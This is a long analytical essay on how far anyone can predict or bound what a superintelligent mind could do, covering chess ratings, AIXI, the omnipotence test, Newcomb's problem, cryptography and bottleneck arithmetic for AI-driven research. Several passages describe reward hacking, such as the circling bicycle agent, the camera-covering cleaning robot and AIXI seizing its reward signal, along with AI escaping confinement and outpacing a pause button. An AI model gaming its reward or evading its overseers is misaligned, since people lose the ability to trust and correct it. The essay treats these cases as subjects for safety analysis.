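We can still predict something about a superintelligent mind. The article *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state in which we are less sure what an agent will do but more sure what the result will be. If you could always predict the next move of the chess program Deep Blue, you could play as well as it did. If you instead give each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance, your chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in 10⁵², but you can be almost certain that Deep Blue will beat you.

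The article contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your predictions for any single turn are therefore the same for both programs. But if Deep Blue plays a move you thought was bad, you probably missed something, whereas if RandomBlue plays it, the move is probably a blunder. You expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue because of what you know about how each program chooses its moves.

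A belief in superior intelligence can be falsifiable. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what he means by calling Kasparov a better player than a lesser grandmaster, given that he couldn't tell their moves apart. He means that he expects the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won, so a draw or a loss would count against his belief.

Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, put numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, her expected share of the points is

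1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Rating lead | Expected points from 100 games |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |
| 800 | 99 |

Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. At that rating, he should have scored about 81 points in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2600. If he had scored only 50, at least one of the ratings would almost certainly have been wrong.

The formula becomes unreliable when the rating gap is very large. It implies that a beginner rated 1000 would score about one point against Stockfish in every 2.3 million games, but nobody has played enough games to check. A rating is also a simplification. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a character in a short story who explains that the single number combines many small differences in skill, which mostly favour the same player in the kinds of position that tend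 to come up. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones showed that an opponent can expose a weakness by steering the game towards an unusual kind of position.

People often use chess to argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, even though nobody can say how. Our confidence in the chess engine Stockfish depends on several things that may be missing in other cases. One is a track record, which no superintelligence has. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing mysterious in predicting Kasparov's victories, because Kasparov had already shown that he could beat ordinary masters.

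Chess also has fixed rules and a known goal. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a beginner can't imagine every move a chess program might make but knows that it won't knock over the board. Outside chess, a superintelligence would have many more options, which makes it more dangerous. But without fixed rules, the outcome is also harder to predict. It isn't clear who the players are, whether one side's gain is the other's loss, or what the AI would count as winning.

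Finally, the claim that a smarter mind would find a way holds only if there is a way. Both sides in chess start with equal forces. If Stockfish has only its king left and a beginner has a king and queen, Stockfish can't win, and the beginner will beat it if she knows the standard method. Yudkowsky's other example has the same limit. He can be sure that a friend will get him to the airport without knowing which way the friend will turn at each junction. But if the airport is 100 kilometres away and the flight leaves in ten minutes, the friend's driving skill makes no difference.

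### "Intelligence is not magic"

Sceptics can make their position just as hard to refute. "Intelligence is not magic" is true in the sense that no mind can break the laws of physics. But people can say it, like "it would find a way", without knowing anything about the task, and someone who answers every claim about a superintelligence with it is no longer considering the claims.

Expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* replies by listing feats that you might well have called impossible if you hadn't heard of the people who performed them. Trevor Rainbolt, who identifies places from photographs, recognised Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire flew over New York for 20 minutes and then drew it on a sheet nearly six metres long, reportedly with the right number of floors and windows. Magnus Carlsen has played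 ten opponents at once while blindfolded. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender.

Surprising human feats are a good reason not to trust our sense of what is impossible, but they don't tell us which other feats are possible. Rainbolt, who guesses where photographs were taken, has studied an enormous number of street photographs, and even a picture of the sky can contain clues to the camera that took it. Videos of his best guesses also leave out the bad ones. Expertium includes the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, who ran his business from prison, as a warning about attempts to confine an AI. But Guzmán had money for bribes and an organisation outside that already obeyed him, and an AI without these would have to get them first.

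François Chollet, who created the widely used AI software Keras, gave a more detailed sceptical argument in 2017. If a better brain were enough to gain great power, he wrote, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world. MIRI asked why the same reasoning wouldn't show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, when people have walked on the Moon and even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. Any argument that would have ruled out something we know exists must contain a mistake. This is an excellent test for sceptical arguments, though an argument that passes it could still have a false conclusion.

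Chollet also argued that a mind needs the right experience as well as a good brain. MIRI agreed that a mind needs some experience but denied that it necessarily needs a lot. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

Sceptics can also protect their position with extra assumptions. A reader of Barnett and colleagues complained that when researchers get a model to behave dangerously, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. That is sometimes fair, such as when the researchers have left the model few other options. But a sceptic who says there is no evidence of danger, and then rejects every experiment that produces some, has made the claim unfalsifiable. Sceptics can avoid this by saying before an experiment which results they would count as evidence of danger.

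### Making a claim testable

Take the claim that a superintelligence would invent nanotechnology. Someone who believed it could make it testable by committing to something like this:

| What to specify | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Mechanism | The AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a machine, which then builds other machines |
| Inputs | Published protein structures, and a laboratory that makes and tests 1,000 designs |
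| Time | Within three years of the first AI that outperforms every human team at protein design |
| Intermediate prediction | Before then, a weaker AI designs a working motor from five new proteins using no more than 1,000 tests |

Specifying a mechanism gives chemists something to criticise. They might show that proteins are too soft for the job, and the believer would then have to propose another mechanism instead of just assuming more intelligence. Listing the inputs stops anyone from assuming that the AI already has whatever it needs. If the AI turns out to need a million tests that the claim didn't list, the claim was wrong even if the machine eventually works.

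Setting a deadline for a claim about a superintelligence prevents believers from saying forever that the AI isn't intelligent enough yet. *Chess and Informatics* recounts how in 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would defeat him at chess by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½. He had named the task, the opponent and the date, so the result was clear. The program did win one game, the first that any computer had won against a master.

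The intermediate prediction matters most when the final test would come too late to be useful. It also has to be something that people with rival theories wouldn't expect. AI systems sometimes find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Yudkowsky's institute has sometimes received credit for foreseeing this, but another reader of Barnett and colleagues pointed out that researchers had already seen it happen. In a 1998 paper, two researchers described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. Engineers with no theory of superintelligence could have predicted more such behaviour. To gain support from such failures, Yudkowsky's theory would have to predict one that those engineers wouldn't.

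## When is it sound to reason about an unlimited mind?

Some people assume unlimited ability on purpose, knowing that nothing real has it, much as physicists calculate how a pendulum would swing without friction. This can be sound, depending on what they infer from it. Unbounded analysis means studying a problem first as if computing power were unlimited, and its standard example is chess.

### Perfect chess on an impossible computer

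In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that had toured Europe and America. He concluded correctly that a man was hiding inside, but for bad reasons. He argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in arithmetic, doesn't follow necessarily from the one before. He also argued that a real chess machine would win every game, and the Turk sometimes lost.

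*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how a machine could play perfectly. Every game must end, because 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move make it a draw. The machine could therefore follow every possible line of play to its end and score each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. Working backwards, it would then give each earlier position the highest score White can reach if it is White's turn, or the lowest Black can reach if it is Black's.

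Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between losing and drawing, and after the second between losing and winning. The position is therefore worth

max[min(+1, 0), min(+1, −1)] = max[0, −1] = 0,

and White should play the first move and accept a draw.

Nobody could run this program on a whole game. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs of moves give 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine checking a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The exact answer is about 10¹⁰⁶ years.)

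But he then applied the same method to a practical program that would look only a few moves ahead. It would estimate who was winning, mainly by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It would then work backwards from these estimates, just as the perfect program works backwards from final results. Deep Blue still searched ahead and estimated in this way when it beat Kasparov 47 years later, although programmers had needed several more ideas to get that far.

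*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the method, argues that people who can't describe a solution even with unlimited computing power are confused about what the problem involves. Poe was confused in this way about chess, and Shannon's program, though impossible to run, would have helped him more than Deep Blue's complicated code.

But the perfect program is a poor guide to how real players behave, even strong ones. Shannon joked that two players of unlimited intellect would look at the board, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

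### What would still go wrong?

Assuming unlimited resources can also help researchers find the hard part of a problem. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) compares this to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. Petrol stations are everywhere, so the driver can ignore them until the rest of the plan is ready, but in an electric car the charging stations might determine the route. The paper argues that computing power and data are becoming plentiful, so AI researchers should imagine having unlimited amounts of both and ask which problems would remain, since scarcity can't be the cause of those.

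Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot whenever a camera shows a clean floor. More computing power would help the robot clean, but it would also help it discover that it could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this incentive, so the company needs a better reward. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, has the same flaw. Hutter defined AIXI exactly, so when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that he had meant something else.

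A reader objected that some failures might appear only with unlimited resources, as quirks of an idealised method that nobody will use. johnswentworth replied that researchers don't have to use the extra resources. Any solution that works on an ordinary computer also works on an infinite one, so removing the limit can't make a problem harder. If one idealised method fails, researchers should look for another before deciding that the problem is hard.

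The argument doesn't work in reverse. A problem that unlimited computing power would solve may still be very hard, as chess was. Data can also be scarce, because no amount of money will buy records that no longer exist.

### The omnipotence test

Some AI safety researchers look for faults in a design by imagining that the AI has unlimited ability. In their omnipotence test, they ask whether it would still behave well if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do harm, they treat that as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such powers. A design that fails the test is safe only as long as their guess about the AI's limits is right.

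Suppose a delivery company tells an AI to minimise its average delivery time. An AI with ordinary powers plans better routes, while one with unlimited powers might move every customer next door to the warehouse, whether or not they wanted to go. Nobody expects this to happen, but imagining it shows that the instruction leaves out something the company cares about. A much weaker AI could exploit the same gap by cancelling every order from a remote village.

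The company could instead let the AI choose only among kinds of plan that people have approved, and have it stop and ask whenever it gains a new ability. That design doesn't depend on how powerful the AI becomes, whereas a pause button works only if the AI can't gain power faster than its programmers can react. The company might still want the button as a backup.

People can apply the test without predicting an omnipotent AI. Similarly, engineers typically make lift cables strong enough to hold about ten times the expected load, in case they have overlooked something, such as a flaw in the steel.

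Unlike a cable, an AI that is safe at the extreme may be dangerous below it. An omniscient medical AI that wanted its patients to live would never give them the wrong drug by mistake, but an AI with the same goal and ordinary knowledge could. Designers also have to ask what the AI would do when it knows only part of what it needs. And since nobody can make an AI omnipotent to test it, they have to work out what it would do at the extreme by reasoning about its design, which may be impossible for a neural network whose goals they can't read.

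### Perfect predictors

Philosophers imagine near-perfect predictors to separate two principles of choice that usually lead to the same decision. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, a predictor examines you and then prepares two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. You then choose, and nothing you do can change what is in the boxes.

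Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the opaque box contains, so you should take both. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what you would expect to get, given that you had chosen it. If the predictor is right with probability R, you would expect

- R × $1,000,000 from taking one box
- $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 from taking both.

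One box is better whenever R is above 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the figures are $900,000 and $101,000.

The theories therefore disagree even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. But Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, you can tell yourself that you are among the 10 per cent it gets wrong. This is much harder to believe at 99.99 per cent. Assuming a nearly perfect predictor removes that excuse, so you have to decide between the theories on principle.

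It may also change the problem. Neal argues that a merely good predictor could exist today. It might sort people into groups, such as philosophy students, and predict that each person will choose as most of their group does. A student's choice has no effect on that prediction, so he thinks she should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor, he argues, would have to simulate her thoughts. She then couldn't tell whether she was the real student or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, her choice would determine what went into the box. He concludes that she should then take only one box, even under causal decision theory.

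That conclusion depends on a disputed view of consciousness, that the simulated student has experiences just like the real one's. Supporters of evidential decision theory would also reject his advice about the merely good predictor. But he is right that we need to know how a predictor works before applying a conclusion about perfect predictors to good ones. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), for example, the predictor reads the policy a program uses to choose, so the policy affects the prediction. With that paper's payoffs, taking one box is best when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55.

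Imagining a perfect predictor gives us no reason to think that a superintelligence would be one, or that people in 2010 could have predicted the machine in Roko's basilisk.

### Returning to finite resources

A guarantee about what a method will conclude given unlimited computation may be worthless to someone who needs an answer sooner. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy asked experts to review papers from MIRI, one of which described a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Given enough computation, the method would eventually recognise certain patterns. A reviewer objected that it might be dangerous on a finite budget, because the guarantee allowed it to be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake later. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that the aim was to fill basic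 gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not to build a perfect reasoner. That is a fair defence of the research, but the guarantee still gives no reason to trust an answer the method produces on a finite budget.

A more basic problem is that AIXI can't represent itself within its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to a man playing a video game. He can hold the entire game in his head, and nothing in the game can touch his brain. AIXI considers every world that a computer could simulate, but no computer can simulate AIXI, so none of those worlds contains AIXI. It therefore can't properly consider the possibility that its thinking takes place in a machine that an anvil could crush. So we can't study how a superintelligence would look after its hardware simply by asking what AIXI would do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out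 that AIXI can't consider worlds containing a second AIXI either.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most direct repair, having the agent treat its own actions as part of the sequence it is learning to predict. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this agent fails to learn even a world where each observation repeats its last action. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

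More elaborate repairs do better. Reflective AIXI, for example, adds worlds containing agents like itself to the list of worlds it considers. Genewein and colleagues credit the 2025 framework with letting an agent reason about itself and other universal agents. But reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation. A real mind is smaller than its world and can't hold a complete model of it, so it has to reason in some other way.

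### The cost of assuming the worst

Safety margins add expense and weight. Aircraft structures need to withstand only about 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service, because a plane built with the margin used for lift cables would be too heavy to be useful.

Worst-case reasoning can also lead people to choose the wrong method. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of linear programming, which includes problems such as finding the cheapest mix of foods that meets a set of nutritional needs. The simplex method, from the 1940s, routinely solves such problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 mathematicians constructed artificial cases that would take it exponentially long. The ellipsoid method, which came later, has no such bad cases, so a worst-case comparison favors it even though it is much slower in practice.

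Roughgarden thinks it makes sense to assume the worst in computer security, where someone may be looking for the weakest point, but calls it "rather paranoid" elsewhere. By that standard, it is more reasonable to assume the worst about an AI that might search for ways around its restrictions than about one that merely makes mistakes. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. One reason, which a reader added, is that the worst case is often much easier to analyse than a realistic one. That is a good reason to start with the worst case, but it doesn't make it any more probable. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about people who imagine the worst outcome and then act "as if it were a certainty".

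### Upper bounds and forecasts

An upper bound is a limit that no mind could exceed, while a forecast is a claim about what some particular mind will probably do. An upper bound can show that something is impossible, or safe from any attacker, but it can't show that anything is likely. If B is a task's ceiling and S is what a superintelligence would achieve, then

S ≤ B.

If success requires more than B, the superintelligence will fail. If it requires less, the superintelligence might succeed or fail, and we can't tell which from the bound.

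Computer engineers use an all-knowing program as a benchmark in this way. A computer keeps some data in a small, fast memory and has to discard something when that memory is full. The best choice is the data it won't need again for the longest time, but identifying that data requires knowing future requests. Engineers can record a day's requests and calculate afterwards how a program that knew them all in advance would have done. If that program would have had to fetch missing data for 18 requests in every hundred, and their own program did so for 20, then no program could have avoided more than two of those 20 fetches.

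Cryptographers make a similar assumption about attackers. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon asked which codes would be safe from an enemy who had unlimited time and knew exactly how the code worked. He called the second assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". Suppose you want to send the word YES. You pick three random letters as a key, say QLB, and add them to the letters of your message, counting A as 0. Y is 24 and Q is 16, which add up to 40. Subtracting 26 leaves 14, or O. The other letters become P and T, so you send OPT.

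An enemy who intercepts OPT can try all 17,576 possible keys, but this won't help. The key JEV would have turned FLY into OPT, and for every other three-letter message there is also exactly one key that would have done so. Since all the keys were equally likely,

likelihood ratio = P(OPT | YES) / P(OPT | FLY) = 1,

and the same is true of any other pair of three-letter messages. The enemy learns nothing about which one you sent.

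Even an attacker with unlimited computing power provably can't read a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the ciphertext alone, so it is valid to conclude that a superintelligence couldn't either. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who steals the key, and an omniscient attacker would already know it. Whether the argument is sound therefore depends on which kind of unlimited ability we assume.

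Shannon proved that this level of secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. To send a five-gigabyte film this way, you would first have to deliver about five gigabytes of random key in secret, and you could never safely use that key again. Most people instead use ciphers with short keys, often 256 bits long. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break these by trying every key.

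We can't conclude from this that a superintelligence will read everyone's messages, because an ordinary computer could never get enough energy to try every key. A superintelligence might find a flaw in the cipher or bribe someone who has the key, but we would need evidence about the cipher and the people who use it to judge how likely that is.

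## How do forecasters bound what an advanced intelligence could do?

Forecasters have to estimate how quickly a superintelligence would cure a disease, because nobody can prove it the way Shannon proved what an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn from a ciphertext. Each method they use gives only part of the answer.

### Designing with known physics

It is sometimes possible to show that a machine would work long before anyone can build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation

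final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel).

A rocket needs about 9.4 km/s to reach orbit, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the fuelled rocket must weigh e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times as much as the empty one. That is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way up.

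Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. The designer uses only well-tested physics, leaves wide margins for error, and chooses a design that is easy to analyse, even if it is clumsy and less efficient. If the design is sound, later engineers with better tools could do at least as well, so the design gives a lower bound on what is possible.

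In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed a mechanical computer that works by sliding rods about a nanometre wide. He calculated that it would carry out about 10¹⁶ instructions a second on one watt. Present AI chips perform about 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second per watt, though the two measures aren't quite the same. Drexler expected electronic computers to be faster, but he could calculate the friction and heat in sliding rods more reliably.

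The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that no machine could assemble such things atom by atom, because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his machines would bring reactive molecules together, as enzymes do, and wouldn't need a finger for every atom. Nobody has built such a machine, so the dispute is still open. If Smalley was right, the computer might be impossible to manufacture even if its design would work. But to show that it was impossible, he would have had to rule out every way of making it, not just the one Drexler described.

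Even a sound design does little to help estimate when anyone will build the machine. Tsiolkovsky could not have worked out from his equation that the first satellite would launch in 1957. A forecaster who accepts Drexler's calculations can say that a superintelligence with the right factory could make an extremely efficient computer, but still has to find out how the superintelligence would get the factory.

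### Where human experts fall short

Another method is to study how humans become experts and ask where an AI could do better. Sotala does this in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, where he divides expertise into recognising patterns and mentally simulating events.

He gives the example of a firefighter whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely quiet and too hot for a small fire. The firefighter felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He at first attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception, but he had seen enough kitchen fires to notice that this one was unusual.

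People develop this sort of skill only if they find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while clinical psychologists, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but intelligence analysts may never learn whether they were right, and their next case may be nothing like the last.

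An AI that got no feedback would have the same problem. But feedback that is too sparse for one person to learn from may be enough for a machine that learns from everyone's cases. A parole officer sees a few hundred prisoners released, while an AI could study the records of millions. So Sotala's approach suggests looking for headroom above human performance in fields where patterns exist but no individual sees enough examples to learn them.

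An early draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also considers the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began running in 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch. The organisers scored them by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

2 × (1 − p)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. In the first year the best volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. That is as if the superforecasters had given 65 per cent to the right answer every time and the others 57 per cent. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and they beat professional analysts who had access to secret information.

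The superforecasters did this mostly by thinking harder about public facts, so the other volunteers and the analysts must have been well below the ceiling. But comparing people doesn't show where the ceiling is. Sotala also quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, and nobody in 1875 could have known which sex they would be.

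The draft concluded that an AI might become a major or even dominant power within days or weeks. The abstract of the later version omits this conclusion. That seems right, because the study of human expertise gives little reason to expect the process to take days instead of years.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. This applies the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the benefit of adding one more unit of something, to intelligence. For example, the marginal return to pilots is low for an air force that has run out of planes, because hiring more of them helps little.

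Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't think it would transform the world within days, because it would run into obstacles that thinking can't remove. Nor does he think these obstacles would make it useless. He lists five:

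| What limits a clever mind | Amodei's example | Possible way round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow experiments | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Use cells in a dish instead of live animals |
| Missing data | Physicists can't choose between theories of particles | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting each other move chaotically | None in general |
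| Human institutions | The law requires clinical trials | Improve how trials are run |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

As the last column suggests, some of these obstacles would hold for a month but not for ten years. Amodei expects them to slow a powerful AI greatly at first, but he expects it to work around more of them over time.

François Chollet thinks that intelligence runs into diminishing returns. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls it a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, and says that increasing it is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, because the ball eventually becomes nearly a perfect sphere. This fits mathematical proofs that even an ideal learner can't extract more from data than the data contain. But Chollet accepts that even smart humans aren't quite at the bound. His argument also limits only one of the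 advantages a superintelligence might have over people, since a mind that was only slightly better at learning could still be vastly faster and run as a million copies.

### Bottleneck arithmetic

Amodei's list doesn't say how much each obstacle matters. For that, forecasters can borrow a formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's work inspired in the 1960s. If a share p of a project's time goes on work that an AI does s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

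speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes ten years, eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the eight years shrink to 29 days and the project takes 2.08 years, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take two years, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. The experiments are a bottleneck, a step that more intelligence doesn't speed up much and that limits how fast the whole project can go.

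The obvious objection is that a better mind wouldn't run the same experiments. Suppose the two years consisted of eight experiments, each lasting three months, one after another. A better mind might see that four of them were unnecessary and run the other four in two pairs. The waiting then takes six months instead of two years. If k is the factor by which the waiting shrinks, the formula becomes

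speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s).

With k = 4, the speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.008), or about 17. But if each of the four experiments depends on the result of the one before, they can't run in pairs, so the waiting takes a year, k is only 2, and the speed-up falls to about 9. The forecaster therefore needs to know the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the last, because a million copies of the AI can't shorten it.

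Running experiments in parallel also requires people or robots. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI will automate physical work later than mental work, and that robots will improve more slowly than software.

A laboratory can also spend more on whatever is slowing it down. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) allows for this in an economic model. About two-thirds of research spending goes on people and the rest on equipment and materials. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of people's work, and all the work machines then do is instant and free. The tasks left to people used to take half the budget (three-quarters of two-thirds) and, in the version of the model that matches Amdahl's formula, half the time. Eliminating the other half of the time makes research twice as fast. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks, which doubles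 their speed, so research becomes 2 × 2 = 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90 per cent of people's work, the tasks left to people used to take a fifteenth of the time and budget, so research can become at most 15 × 15 = 225 times as fast.

These figures are higher than those from Amdahl's formula because they are based on the assumption that money speeds up the slow tasks, as it can when a laboratory hires more technicians. Where money can't speed up the slow step, as with cell division, the limits are 2 and 15.

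Jones concludes that how many tasks an AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In his model, even an AI that is infinitely good at the tasks it already does can't make research ten times faster until it takes over about half of the research tasks people still do. He points out that his computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. He expects much larger gains in mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development. The hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch in 2026 fit this pattern.

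### How much could AI itself improve?

Bottlenecks also affect how intelligent AI becomes. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates how much AI can improve before it reaches physical limits. It measures this improvement in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

Forethought estimates how far AI software could improve by comparing AI with the brain. It estimates that a person learns what she knows with about 10²⁴ operations, and it assumed that training GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹, so matching the brain would be a 100,000-fold improvement. Better teaching material and better learning methods than the brain's might add a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, which puts the total software improvement between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵, with 10¹² in the middle. Chips could become about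 a million times more efficient before reaching the minimum energy for erasing a bit, and solar power collected on Earth could run about 100,000 times as many chips. Multiplying the middle software estimate by these two hardware factors gives 10²³.

These numbers are rough. The figure for chips assumes that each operation erases about ten bits. If it erased a thousand, the room for improvement would be about 30,000-fold instead of 3 million-fold, before Forethought's rounding. Even that would be a lot of room for improvement, so physical limits probably won't stop AI from improving in the next few years. The estimate doesn't show that AI will ever get close to those limits, or how capable it would be if it did.

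Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. Chips get 1.5 times better for the money, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and software becomes 3 times as efficient, which multiply to about 11. At that rate it would take 23 years to use up Forethought's 10²³. Genewein and colleagues don't assume that growth will last that long, and list seven things that could slow it:

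- AI companies could run short of good training data.
- Chips, energy and money could run short.
- Neural networks could turn out to be the wrong approach.
- Research could get harder as the easy discoveries run out.
- AI trained on human concepts might not form new ones.
- People might be unable to grade systems that outperform them.
- Governments or companies could slow AI down on purpose.

They also suggest a possible way around each limit. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes many years, but a company with AI researchers could run 18 times as many copies of them after little more than a year of growth at the present rate. This comparison covers only the thinking, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments.

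The worry about concepts is harder to answer. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if someone trained a modern AI on as much text as is used today, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the AI would arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. They don't say how much any of the seven would slow progress, and call this an open research question.

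### Measuring the speed-up inside AI companies

AI research is one field where forecasters can check such estimates against data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that AI agents in its research organisation did 3.1 working days of effort for each day a person worked. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the agents would have roughly quadrupled the organisation's workforce. OpenAI did not claim research had become four times faster. It expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time. Computing power is another constraint. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

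In November OpenAI released figures for tasks that agents completed with no help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by kind of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

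The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of what 46 per cent could mean. If all of AI research consisted of such tasks, and agents finished 46 per cent of them instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9

times faster. The same sum for March gives 1.3. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and clean up after failures, and because researchers probably hand over the tasks that they expect agents to manage. It could also be larger, because agents make it cheap to try things that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

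Tests outside the companies suggest greater ability than the companies' own measurements do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark tasks gave lengths 33 times those that OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times those that Google measured. The scenario *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high by the same standard. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic grading, which much real research lacks. METR researchers also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the abilities needed for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. A forecaster who extrapolates from benchmarks should therefore expect performance on real work to lag behind but keep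 improving, since OpenAI's own success rate for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

### Disagreement in numbers

When forecasters disagree, a single date can hide how uncertain they are. If a survey asks experts when AI will outperform professionals at every kind of desk work, a median answer of 2050 means only that about half the answers were earlier and half later.

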